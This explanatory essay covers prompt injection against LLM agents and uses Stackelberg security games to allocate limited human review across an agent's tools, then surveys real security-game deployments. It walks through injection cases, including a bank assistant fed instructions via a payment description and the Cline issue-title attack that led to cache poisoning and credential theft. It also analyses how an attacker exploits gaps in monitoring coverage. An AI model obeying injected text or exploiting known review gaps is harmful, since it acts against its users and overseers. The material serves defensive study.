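# Security games and the allocation of limited monitoring across an AI agent's tools

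## Prompt injection, agent tools and the limits of monitoring

Security games are mathematical models of a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who can study the guards before choosing where to strike. Security agencies have used them to schedule patrols at airports, in ports and on trains. People who run AI agents now face a similar problem, because outsiders can sometimes turn an agent against its user, and reviewers have time to check only some of what the agent does.

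An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a command line or a payment service. Usage varies, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Some agents browse the web, some write and run code, and some answer questions inside a banking app.

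### How text can redirect an agent

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces more text. It can affect anything else only through a surrounding program, the harness, which finds requests in the model's output and carries them out. Each request is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. For a command-line tool, the arguments are the command to run and perhaps a time limit. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final answer, and a long task may repeat this loop dozens of times.

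The model receives everything through one channel, including the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and any web page the agent has just fetched. No reliable boundary separates instructions from other content, and prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, a user types malicious instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the agent acts for the attacker while working for someone else.

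In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test attack on the assistant of the online bank Bunq. They sent a customer a transfer of €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in the description field. Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the description along with the other records, and the model treated it as an instruction, so the attacker could use the assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message. The attack required no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

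Injected instructions can reach an agent through many channels besides transaction descriptions. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, lists documents, web pages, support tickets, logs, runbooks (written procedures for operators) and the outputs of other tools. Criminals already use several of these channels. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that led two AI agents, Grok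 and Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet.

Evidence so far suggests that better models may not solve the problem of prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026) paired 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tested 19 models with 41,824 attacks. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, the models seldom refused outright, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust. Strengthening the agent's instructions helped more than any other single defence tested, though its effect on the agent's usefulness varied by model.

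### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an agent to their GitHub project to sort incoming issues (problem reports). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent's software pasted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. The agent's tools included Bash, a command line.

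In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan worked out what that combination could lead to. Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing the package ran a script inside it, which the model had no chance to inspect. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's project, and the agent ran the install command every time.

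The agent's permissions should have limited the damage it could do, because they covered little more than reading the project's code and writing to issues, as Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains. But the agent shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code through the agent could fill the cache with more than ten gigabytes of junk to push out the genuine files, then put doctored ones in their place. The nightly job would load the doctored files at about two in the morning, which would let the attacker steal the credentials used to publish Cline to its users.

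Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, tried several times to reach someone at the company, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but then deleted the wrong credential while replacing its credentials. On February 17 an unknown party used the surviving credential to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the same credential could have been used to publish malware.

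It is still uncertain whether the intruder got in through an issue title. Khan thinks this is the most obvious route but calls the matter unclear, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" exploited the agent. Khan's test does establish that the route was open and that an attacker using it would have done the harm through the command line.

### Three kinds of monitoring

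An operator can meet such an attack before the call runs, while it runs, or afterwards.

In human review, the harness holds a proposed call until a person approves it. Sending the call to that person is called escalation. If the reviewer recognises the attack and refuses the call, this prevents the harm. But an attack can be hard to recognise. The address in Khan's install command began with the name of Cline's own repository, because GitHub lets a change made in someone else's copy of a project appear under the original's address. A busy maintainer could easily have approved the command.

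Reviewing an agent's calls takes attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 of them ask for approval at run time. They note that a single request to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file written and each command run. People who face that many prompts tend to stop reading them. Even a reviewer who never tires has to interrupt other work to answer, and the agent sits idle until they do. Cline's maintainers had installed their agent to save effort, and reviewing every call it made would have undone much of that saving.

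A sandbox limits the damage a malicious call can do, even if nobody recognises the call as malicious. It is a closed environment that restricts which files, passwords and parts of the network a call can reach, so the malicious call still runs but can steal or break little. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that has limited impact inside a tight sandbox could leak data or change systems without authorisation if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

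Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. An agent with no network connection cannot fetch malware or the software it needs. Wang and colleagues describe the network-isolated container of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as safe but obstructive, while Aider, another coding tool, has no sandbox and causes no friction. In products between these extremes, users tend to widen the limits by clicking "always allow", and the products offer no principled way of narrowing them again. Some restrictions cause little inconvenience. Khan advised Cline to remove the command line and file-writing tools from an agent that only had to sort issues, and to stop loading cached files into release jobs, which would add a few minutes to each build. Allowing an email assistant to write only to approved addresses limits its usefulness much more.

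The Cline case also shows how a sandbox can fail. The maintainers had restricted the agent's permissions. Those restrictions held, but the attack bypassed them through a cache that nobody had realised the agent could reach.

A log records the agent's calls, with their arguments and results. It lets someone find harm later and repair it if possible, but it does not prevent the harm. Cline could revoke a stolen credential and withdraw a bad release. The owner of an emptied cryptocurrency wallet can do much less, and no one can make a leaked mailbox private again.

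Logs need storage and analysis, and the analysis is usually harder to supply. The records of Cline's nightly job showed odd failures between January 31 and February 3, two weeks before the unauthorised release. Khan, an outside observer, noticed that they matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and published. Anyone else who knew those traces could have recognised them. After the disclosure, Cline reviewed every release since December and correctly found that none was unauthorised. It also checked that its old publishing credentials no longer worked, but the page it used didn't list the one that still did. A full record of what an assistant has done also contains its user's private information, which someone has to protect.

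Operators can combine all three and add automatic checks, such as classifiers that flag suspicious text, to reduce how much people have to review. The shortage remains, because specialists can't approve calls while they are reading last week's logs, and a sandbox tight enough to make review unnecessary would often leave the agent unable to do its job.

### An assistant with four tools

Suppose, for example, a company gives an employee an assistant with four tools: payments, email, a command line and a calendar. An attacker who plants an injection in something the assistant reads can try to misuse any one of them. An attack that nobody stops is worth the following amounts to the attacker, depending on the tool.

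| Tool | Example of an attack | Worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Send money to the attacker's account | 10 |
| Email | Forward private messages to the attacker | 6 |
| Command line | Run the attacker's program | 4 |
| Calendar | Add a false meeting | 1 |

The numbers are invented, and their unit does not matter. They represent how much more the attacker wants one outcome than another, so one fraudulent payment is worth ten false meetings. The ranking of the tools is specific to this assistant. In Cline's project, the command line gave access to everything of value, whereas this assistant's command line is assumed to run on a machine with little worth taking.

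Taking a tool away would help. The assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information to the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three is much harder to use for stealing data. But an assistant that can't read or answer mail from strangers would be much less useful, so suppose that the company keeps all four tools and relies on human review. Its staff can review one call in four on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the assistant uses each tool equally often.

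The staff have time to review a quarter of all calls. Payments are the most valuable tool and make up exactly a quarter of calls, so the staff could review every payment, but then they would review no emails. An attacker who found this out would write an injection that forwards the employee's mail, which is worth 6 instead of 10 but which no one would review. If the staff instead reviewed a quarter of the calls to each tool, three in four payments would go through unreviewed, and some of the staff's time would go to calendar entries, which hardly need review.

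This matters more because some attackers choose their targets with the defence in mind. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting agents at the moment of execution, points to attackers who tailor the injected text or the choice of tool to the defence in place. Learning about the defence can be easy. Cline kept its agent's configuration file in a public repository, including the full list of tools and the rule that let anyone trigger the agent.

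The company needs a rule for choosing which tool calls its staff will check, and it should expect an attacker to learn a good deal about that rule and look for gaps in coverage. How should it allocate its limited checks against such an attacker?

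## The security game, defined and solved for an agent with four tools

The company can treat its problem as a Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to an allocation, which may be random, and the attacker picks a target knowing that allocation. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm moves before its rival. In the security version, the defender moves first because patrols are visible. A burglar who watches a street long enough learns how often the police come by, and someone who probes an agent long enough may learn how often the company checks the agent's payments.

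### Targets, coverage and payoffs

A target is anything the attacker can choose to attack, here the assistant's four tools. The coverage of a target is the probability that someone is inspecting it when the attack comes. If email has a coverage of 1/4, the harness holds each outgoing email for review with probability 1/4. The staff can review a quarter of all calls and the assistant uses each tool equally often, so the four coverages can average at most 1/4 and add up to at most 1. That maximum total is the company's budget.

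The compact form of the game comes from *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). Each target has four payoffs, one each for the attacker and the defender when an attack on it is inspected and when it is not. In the paper's example, an uninspected attack gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20, while an inspected attack gives the attacker −10 and the defender 5. The two sides' payoffs need not sum to zero. The usual definition requires only that inspecting an attack raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's.

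The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the loss is the same whether the reviewer was reading an email or a calendar entry. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for the oversight of AI systems and describes this independence as a common assumption. It makes large games manageable because the defender can work with one coverage per target instead of every possible assignment of inspectors. With 100 targets and 10 inspectors, there are about 17 trillion assignments but only 100 coverages.

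For the assistant, let R be the attacker's gain from a successful attack, which is 10 for payments, 6 for email, 4 for the command line and 1 for the calendar. Let P be the attacker's loss if caught. Suppose that P is 2 for every tool, since a caught attacker loses the work that went into the injection and perhaps the account that delivered it. Suppose also that a reviewer who inspects an attack always recognises it, although real reviewers miss some. An attack on a tool with coverage c then succeeds with probability 1 − c and fails with probability c, so on average the attacker can expect

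(1 − c)R − cP = R − c(R + P).

For payments this comes to 10 − 12c. An attack is worth 10 if the staff review no payments and 4 if they review half. Its value falls to zero only when they review five in six.

The multiplier R + P is the difference between the attacker's payoff from an attack that succeeds and from one that is caught. It is largest for the most valuable tool, so a given amount of reviewing reduces the attacker's expected payoff most there. One more percentage point of coverage lowers the expected payoff from attacking payments by 0.12, but lowers the expected payoff from attacking the calendar by only 0.03.

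### The best commitment

To choose its coverages, the company has to work out how the attacker would respond to each possible choice. The standard solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which has three conditions:

- Whatever coverages the company chooses, the attacker attacks a tool with the highest expected payoff.
- If several tools tie for the highest payoff, the attacker picks the one whose loss the company minds least.
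- The company foresees all this and chooses the coverages that leave it best off.

The condition on ties looks too generous to the company, but it turns out to matter only when the two sides value outcomes differently.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for computing the best random commitment, which Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. For each of the attacker's options, the method considers only the commitments that make that option the attacker's best reply, and finds the one that is best for the defender. It then keeps the best result across all the options. Each search is a linear program, a problem that maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly, and the assistant would need only four, one for each tool.

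A single linear program is enough if the game is zero-sum, so that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. Suppose for now that this holds for the assistant. The company loses 10 when an attacker steals 10, and it counts the attacker's loss of 2 as a gain of 2 for itself. It then has only one aim, which is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. If v stands for the attacker's best payoff, the company has to minimise v subject to these constraints:

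- R − c(R + P) ≤ v for each of the four tools
- the four coverages add up to at most 1
- each coverage lies between 0 and 1

The first constraint keeps v at least as high as the payoff from every tool, so minimising v makes it equal to the highest of those payoffs.

The solution is also the company's maximin strategy, the allocation with the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker does. To find it, the company would identify the most harmful attack against each possible allocation, then choose the allocation for which that harm is smallest. In a zero-sum game, the attack that harms the company most also benefits the attacker most, so a well-informed attacker would choose the same attack the company plans for in the worst case. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which applies when neither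 side sees the other's choice first, gives the same allocation.

The result therefore does not depend on the attacker being watchful. Someone who picks a tool at random, or who has misunderstood the company's rule, still gains no more than v on average.

### Solving the example step by step

The four-tool game is small enough to solve by hand. If the staff reviewed nothing, the attacker would attack payments and gain 10. Email is the next best target, worth 6. The first reviews should therefore all go to payments, until attacking payments is also worth only 6. Solving 10 − 12c = 6 gives a coverage c of 1/3.

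Reviewing more payments alone would achieve nothing, because the attacker would switch to email and still get 6. The company now has to lower the attacker's payoff from both tools together. The next-highest payoff is 4, from the command line. Lowering the other two to 4 takes a coverage of 1/2 for payments and 1/4 for email, which uses 3/4 of the budget.

The attacker's payoff is now 4 for each of three tools, and the company has coverage of 1/4 left to allocate. Lowering all three payoffs by 1 would take coverage of 1/12 for payments, 1/8 for email and 1/6 for the command line, or 3/8 in total. The remaining 1/4 is two-thirds of 3/8, so it lowers each payoff by 2/3 of a point, from 4 to 3.33.

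| Attacker's best payoff | Payments | Email | Command line | Calendar | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3.33 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1 |

The calendar gets no reviews. Adding a false meeting is worth only 1 to the attacker even if nobody checks the calendar, so a sensible attacker would target another tool and get 3.33 instead. In a batch of 100 calls, 25 to each tool, the staff would review about 14 payments, 8 emails and 3 commands.

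The best coverages here are unique, as Korzhyk and colleagues prove for games in which any inspector can cover any single target and no target's payoff for a caught attacker equals v. Their formula gives a coverage of (R − v)/(R + P) to every tool worth more than v to the attacker, and zero to every other tool.

Kiekintveld and colleagues call this procedure ORIGAMI, for "Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference". It sorts the targets by their value to the attacker and adds them one at a time, as above. It stops when the budget runs out or when some target reaches full coverage and cannot be inspected more often. In their tests, the fastest earlier method took almost five minutes on average for games with 20 targets and ran out of memory on larger ones. ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 inspectors in about an hour and a half on 2009 hardware. The computation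 would be easy for a company whose agents have hundreds of tools.

ORIGAMI requires that every inspector can cover every target. Air marshals can't, because they have to fly round trips, and Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote a slower program for such cases. A company would have a similar problem if its accountants could judge payments but couldn't read shell commands.

Real assistants also use some tools more often than others, which is easy to account for. The company multiplies each tool's coverage by its share of all calls, and the results must add up to no more than the quarter that staff can review. Suppose that payments make up 5% of calls, email 50%, the command line 25% and the calendar 20%. The same procedure then gives coverages of about 58% for payments, 37% for email and 15% for the command line, and the attacker gets 3.08. The company does a little better than before because its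 most valuable tool is now rarely used, so covering it takes few reviews.

### Why simpler rules do worse

If the agent again uses the four tools equally often, the company could instead follow one of three simpler rules. It could review a quarter of the calls to every tool, review all the payments and nothing else, or divide its reviews among the tools in proportion to their value. The proportional rule covers 10/21 of the payment calls, 6/21 of the email calls, 4/21 of the command-line calls and 1/21 of the calendar calls. The table shows what an attack on each tool would be worth under each rule.

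| Rule | Payments | Email | Command line | Calendar | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Payments only | −2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Proportional to value | 4.29 | 3.71 | 2.86 | 0.86 | 4.29 |
| Equilibrium | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

Uniform coverage does worst, and reviewing only payments still sends the attacker to email. The proportional rule is much better than either, and a sensible manager would probably come up with it. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, object that weighting by value ignores the attacker's response to the defence. In this example, the omission raises the attacker's payoff by about 29%, from 3.33 to 4.29.

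The proportional rule is not optimal because some of its reviews achieve nothing. An attacker facing it would target payments, for a payoff of 4.29. Attacking the calendar is worth only 0.86, and would be worth only 1 without any reviews, so the staff could stop checking the calendar and no attacker would switch to it. Spending that time on payments instead would lower the attacker's best payoff. Some of the reviews of email and the command line could also be moved to payments for the same reason.

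The company can keep making such improvements as long as an attack on some reviewed tool is worth less to the attacker than an attack on the best target. The improvements end when attacks on all the reviewed tools are worth the same, which is why the solution leaves the attacker indifferent among payments, email and the command line. Any further shift makes things worse. For example, if the staff moved one percentage point of coverage from email to payments, an attack on email would be worth 3.41, and the attacker would choose it.

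The attacker still gains from an attack under the best rule, but gains less. To make every attack worthless, the company would need a coverage of R/(R + P) on each tool, for a total of 2.58 across the four tools. The staff would have to review about 65% of all calls, but can manage only 25%. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) also calculates the cheapest defence that deters attacks, but its defender spends money on finding and repairing weaknesses and does not divide inspections among targets.

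### Why the reviews have to be random

One way for the staff to give payments a coverage of 5/9 is to follow a timetable that repeats every nine days, with five days for reviewing payments, three for email and one for the command line. Over the long run, this gives exactly the coverages in the solution. But an attacker who knows the timetable and can control when the injection takes effect will choose a day when nobody is checking payments and get the full 10.

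Drawing lots every morning to decide which tool to watch doesn't help if the attacker can find out the result. On the five days in nine when the draw picks payments, the attacker targets email and gets 6. On the other days the attacker targets payments and gets 10. The average is 7.78, which is worse for the company than uniform coverage. Conitzer makes the general point that committing to a random rule is different from choosing a fixed rule at random, because in the second case the attacker sees the choice before acting. If the attacker always sees the choice, the company does better to watch payments every day, which limits the attacker to 6.

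The draw therefore has to happen after the attacker can no longer react to it. This is simple with an agent, because the harness can draw a random number between 0 and 1 each time the assistant requests a payment, and hold the payment for review if the number is below 5/9. Even an attacker who knows the 5/9 figure can't tell whether a reviewer will see a particular payment. Software should make the draw because, as Ordóñez and colleagues point out, people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns.

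Rules that depend on the content of a call need the same care. A company might review every payment above €500 and none below. The attacker writes the injection and can ask for €499. The threshold helps by limiting what an unreviewed payment can be worth, but in the game it splits payments into two targets, and the smaller payments have no coverage.

Because the rule is random, the company loses nothing if the attacker learns it. Conitzer explains that in a zero-sum game, committing to the best random strategy in advance neither helps nor hurts. In other games it can help, and von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. Committing to a fixed move can leave a player worse off. For example, a player who announces "rock" before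 a game of rock, paper, scissors lets the opponent win by playing paper.

### When the two sides value outcomes differently

The zero-sum assumption is roughly right for stolen money but may be far off for email. Suppose a leaked mailbox is still worth 6 to the attacker, but the company loses 30 because the mailbox contains customers' data. The company's losses from the other tools are still 10, 4 and 1, and it loses nothing when a reviewer stops an attack.

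The equilibrium coverages stay at 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, so the company reviews no more email than before. ORIGAMI doesn't use the defender's payoffs, but Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that it still finds the defender's best commitment, as long as inspections help the defender and hurt the attacker. The company cares only about the attack that happens. If it moved reviews to email, the attacker would switch to another tool, which would have less coverage than before.

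The condition on ties matters here because attacks on email, payments and the command line are all worth 3.33 to the attacker under these coverages, but they cost the company 20, 4.44 and 3.56 on average. The condition assumes that the attacker picks the command line, the best of the three for the company. An attacker has no reason to do the company this favour, but the company can create one by lowering the coverage of the command line from 11% to 10%. An attack there is then worth 3.40, which makes it the attacker's first choice, and the company expects to lose 3.60, only slightly more than 3.56.

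This kind of nudge is the usual defence of the strong equilibrium. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that, in most games, the defender can get as close as it likes to the favourable outcome without relying on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour. Security games need this argument more than most games do. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) points out that ties recur in these games, and that researchers had long relied on the nudging argument for many types of security game without systematically studying whether it applied.

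Even where the theorem holds, the company must know the attacker's values precisely, because the nudge makes the command line better than email for the attacker by only 0.07. If the attacker values a mailbox at 7 instead of 6, attacking email is worth about 4, and the company loses 20 instead of 3.60.

The maximin strategy avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the attacker's values. It minimizes the company's worst-case loss by setting coverage at 3/4 for email and 1/4 for payments. The company then loses at most 7.50 on average, whichever tool the attacker chooses. This is about twice what it would lose under the equilibrium if it has judged the attacker correctly, but less than half if it has misjudged the attacker badly.

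Korzhyk and colleagues give a simpler example of the same difference. Their attacker likes three targets equally, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker, depending on the target. Covering each target a third of the time minimizes the attacker's payoff, while the maximin strategy covers them with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. A company usually knows how much a leak would harm it better than it knows what attackers want, which is a reason to lean towards maximin when the two sides' stakes differ widely.

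### What the solution takes for granted

The attacker's payoff of 3.33 in the zero-sum example depends on several premises, and some of them matter more than others.

- The company has listed the right targets. If the command line can also send payments, an attack through it may be worth 10 instead of 4. With a coverage of only 1/9, the attacker can expect 8.67.
- The company knows what each target is worth. If the attacker values the employee's mail at 9 instead of 6, attacking email is worth 5.33.
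- An inspection always recognises an attack. If reviewers recognise only half of the attacks they see, an attack on payments is worth 6.67, which is hardly better for the company than uniform coverage with perfect reviewers.
- The attacker knows the rule and picks the best target. In a zero-sum game the company is safe if this is false, because 3.33 is the most that any attacker can expect. It may still be wasting effort. Against someone who always goes for payments, the staff could review every payment and leave the attacker with a loss of 2.
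- One attacker makes one attack on one target. An attacker who loses only 2 by getting caught may simply try again. A single injection may also tell the assistant to forward the mail and send a payment, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that the best commitment can change when an attacker can hit two targets at once.

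## What the field deployments did and what was measured

The solution to the four-tool example rests on assumptions that calculation alone can't test. Some evidence about them comes from agencies that used security games to schedule real patrols. Police at Los Angeles airport were the first, in 2007, followed by air marshals, the US Coast Guard, transit police and wildlife rangers. They all used software from a group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California (USC) and later at Harvard.

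People who praise these systems often conflate three claims: that the systems made schedules harder to predict, helped patrols catch more offenders, and deterred attackers. The evidence for unpredictability is fairly good. One small controlled trial supports the claim about catching offenders, at least for fare dodgers on a single train line. The evidence for deterrence is little more than expert opinion.

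### Dogs and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have too few officers and dogs to watch all eight terminals and the several inbound roads at once. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) to decide where and when to put vehicle checkpoints on those roads, and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs should patrol each hour. ARMOR solves a security game, using payoffs that airport experts helped set, and draws each schedule at random from the solution.

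Before ARMOR, the police checkpoint schedules at LAX were easy to learn. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it through a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that they varied the cycle a little but never used the same checkpoint two days running. An attacker who noticed this would always know one road that would have no checkpoint the next day. In simulations where the attacker could watch for up to 100 days and look for simple patterns, ARMOR's schedules did better than the old ones.

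ARMOR's advantage was even larger over uniform schedules, in which a dog team is equally likely to visit any terminal. Jain and colleagues found that, in their model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR outperformed six scheduled uniformly. The three teams had an average reward of 1.11 for the police, on the model's arbitrary scale, compared with −1.47 for the six. Six teams scheduled by ARMOR averaged 4.41.

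This result is less surprising than it sounds. In the four-tool example, uniform review would have to cover 5/9 of all calls to hold the attacker's expected payoff to 3.33, while the equilibrium schedule does so by covering a quarter of them. The game's schedule is also optimal by construction, provided that the payoffs are right and the attacker behaves as assumed. A simulation that shares those assumptions can estimate how much the police would gain from the game's schedule, but it could not have shown another schedule doing better.

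Evidence from outside the model is much weaker. By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. That month they found guns in seven stops, and one vehicle held 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues also report that drug offences found at checkpoints rose from 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR to 30 in 2008, and that total violations rose substantially.

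However, the police also had a bigger security budget than before and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would have produced more finds under almost any schedule. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the counts for this reason, and they give no rate per vehicle or per hour of checking that might correct for it. They also do not use a comparable airport or period without ARMOR as a control.

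It is also unclear whether the finds had anything to do with terrorism, the threat in the model. Taylor and colleagues call the January list inconclusive but encouraging, and write that "potential attackers are being caught at a high rate". But three of the seven stops ended without an arrest, and a driver with a shotgun in the boot is not necessarily planning to attack an airport. The rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many weapons went past the checkpoints unnoticed.

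The remaining support comes from people who knew the system. An assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional hearing that the airport had become safer in 18 months, partly thanks to ARMOR. Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. The officers could override its schedules and chose not to. This suggests that ARMOR was practical and had no obvious flaw, since a badly designed schedule would probably have annoyed experienced officers quickly, but it doesn't show how much safer the airport became.

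### Air marshals and a secret evaluation

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on a small share of US airlines' flights. Its version of the software, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), treats flights as the targets and marshals as the resource. Since marshals fly round trips, a marshal assigned to an outbound flight must also cover a return flight.

Jain and colleagues tested IRIS on a week of real data covering 2,571 flights in a region they don't name for security reasons. Uniform scheduling achieved 81% of IRIS's reward, but the payoffs and the marshals' home cities were hypothetical. The service ran its own evaluation, using both numbers and expert judgement, and concluded that IRIS met its requirements. Beyond that, it disclosed only that it would start using the software on a trial basis. Limited use began in October 2009.

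IRIS may have had an outside review. In *Game Theory and Security*, a Harvard lecture, Tambe (2022) said that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, and cited a document by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The document's number dates it to the fiscal year that ended in September 2009, so any such comparison would predate IRIS's use. The lecture doesn't explain what the auditors measured or whether they made the comparison themselves, and a six-month comparison of schedulers would be better evidence about the quality of schedules than about hijackers.

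*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a later account by the system's developers, mentions an independent evaluation by the Transportation Security Administration that found IRIS useful. The agency was independent of the researchers, but it includes the air marshals, who use IRIS. The favourable verdict therefore came from the system's users, and the public has no means of checking it.

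### Patrol boats in Boston

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in the port of Boston in April 2011. *PROTECT*, the paper by An, Shieh and colleagues, describes a first attempt to plan routes from each target to almost any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and did not account for crews often being able to watch several targets at once, and the Coast Guard saw it as micromanagement. So the researchers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol starts at the base, visits some of the areas and returns within a time limit.

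PROTECT also chooses which activity the crew performs at each area. A longer activity is more likely to stop an attack but leaves less time for other areas. Suppose that stopping an attack on a target is worth 150 to the defender, a successful attack there is worth −50, and a short activity stops half of all attacks. If the attacker picks that target, a patrol that includes the short activity is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50 on average. To measure how well a schedule protects a target, PROTECT multiplies each patrol's probability by the chance that its activity there stops an attack, then adds the results to get the target's effective coverage. In the airport model and the four-tool example, a target is either covered or uncovered. A reviewer of an agent's tool calls faces a choice closer to the boat crew's, between many quick checks and a few careful ones.

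PROTECT also assumes an attacker who makes mistakes, but its evaluation in the port doesn't test that assumption. The Coast Guard released charts of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week, with the scale blurred for security. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day and dropped off on another, and a valuable target might get more visits than its neighbours one day and fewer the next. Afterwards, patrols no longer dropped off on one day, and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. The charts are the most direct evidence from any of these deployments that a real schedule became less predictable.

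The random schedules looked wrong to some users. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. It was working properly. If 60 patrols are each equally likely to start in any of the 24 hours, about two hours will get no patrol on average. A person writing the schedule by hand would have filled those gaps, which would have made the next patrol easier to guess.

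In his lecture, Tambe reports that the new patrols in Boston increased the defender's expected utility by 350%. The model calculates expected utility from assumed payoffs and an assumed attacker, so the figure is a modeled improvement, not a measured drop in risk.

To assess the patrols, the Coast Guard used a team of mock attackers who were meant to think like people with ties to al-Qaeda. The team compared the port before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had increased. An and colleagues give no figures for this. The team had also helped improve the guidance to boat crews on how to patrol, so it was partly assessing the effects of its own advice.

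The new guidance also makes another result harder to interpret. Crews filed no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards, with no more boats than before. An and colleagues attribute the better patrols to the software and the guidance together. The lack of earlier documented reports in a busy port also suggests that part of the increase may come from a change in what crews wrote down.

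### Fare checks on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is much easier to study than crimes that endanger lives, because there are many offenders to count and a bad patrol schedule only loses some fares. The Los Angeles Metro's trains had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers at the time, so passengers could board without the ticket they were required to buy. Sheriff's officers checked some passengers for tickets.

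TRUSTS, the first program for the Metro, gave officers timetables, but an officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, which made the rest of the timetable useless. Interruptions like this happened in four of five trial patrols. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) replaced the timetable with a policy that covers every station and time, so a delayed officer could get a new schedule from a phone app wherever they were. In simulations, even a 5% chance of delay raised fare evasion from 11.2% to 74.3% if officers abandoned interrupted schedules, but barely raised it under the new policy.

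The researchers then ran a trial on the 22-station Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed the game's schedules on 11 days and random ones on the other 10. The random scheduler gave every available move the same probability, which Delle Fave and colleagues say is how security agencies randomise without game theory. Nobody told the officers which kind of schedule they had. If they thought a location was a waste of time, they could go somewhere better and ask for a new schedule from there.

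| | Game schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Days of patrol | 11 | 10 |
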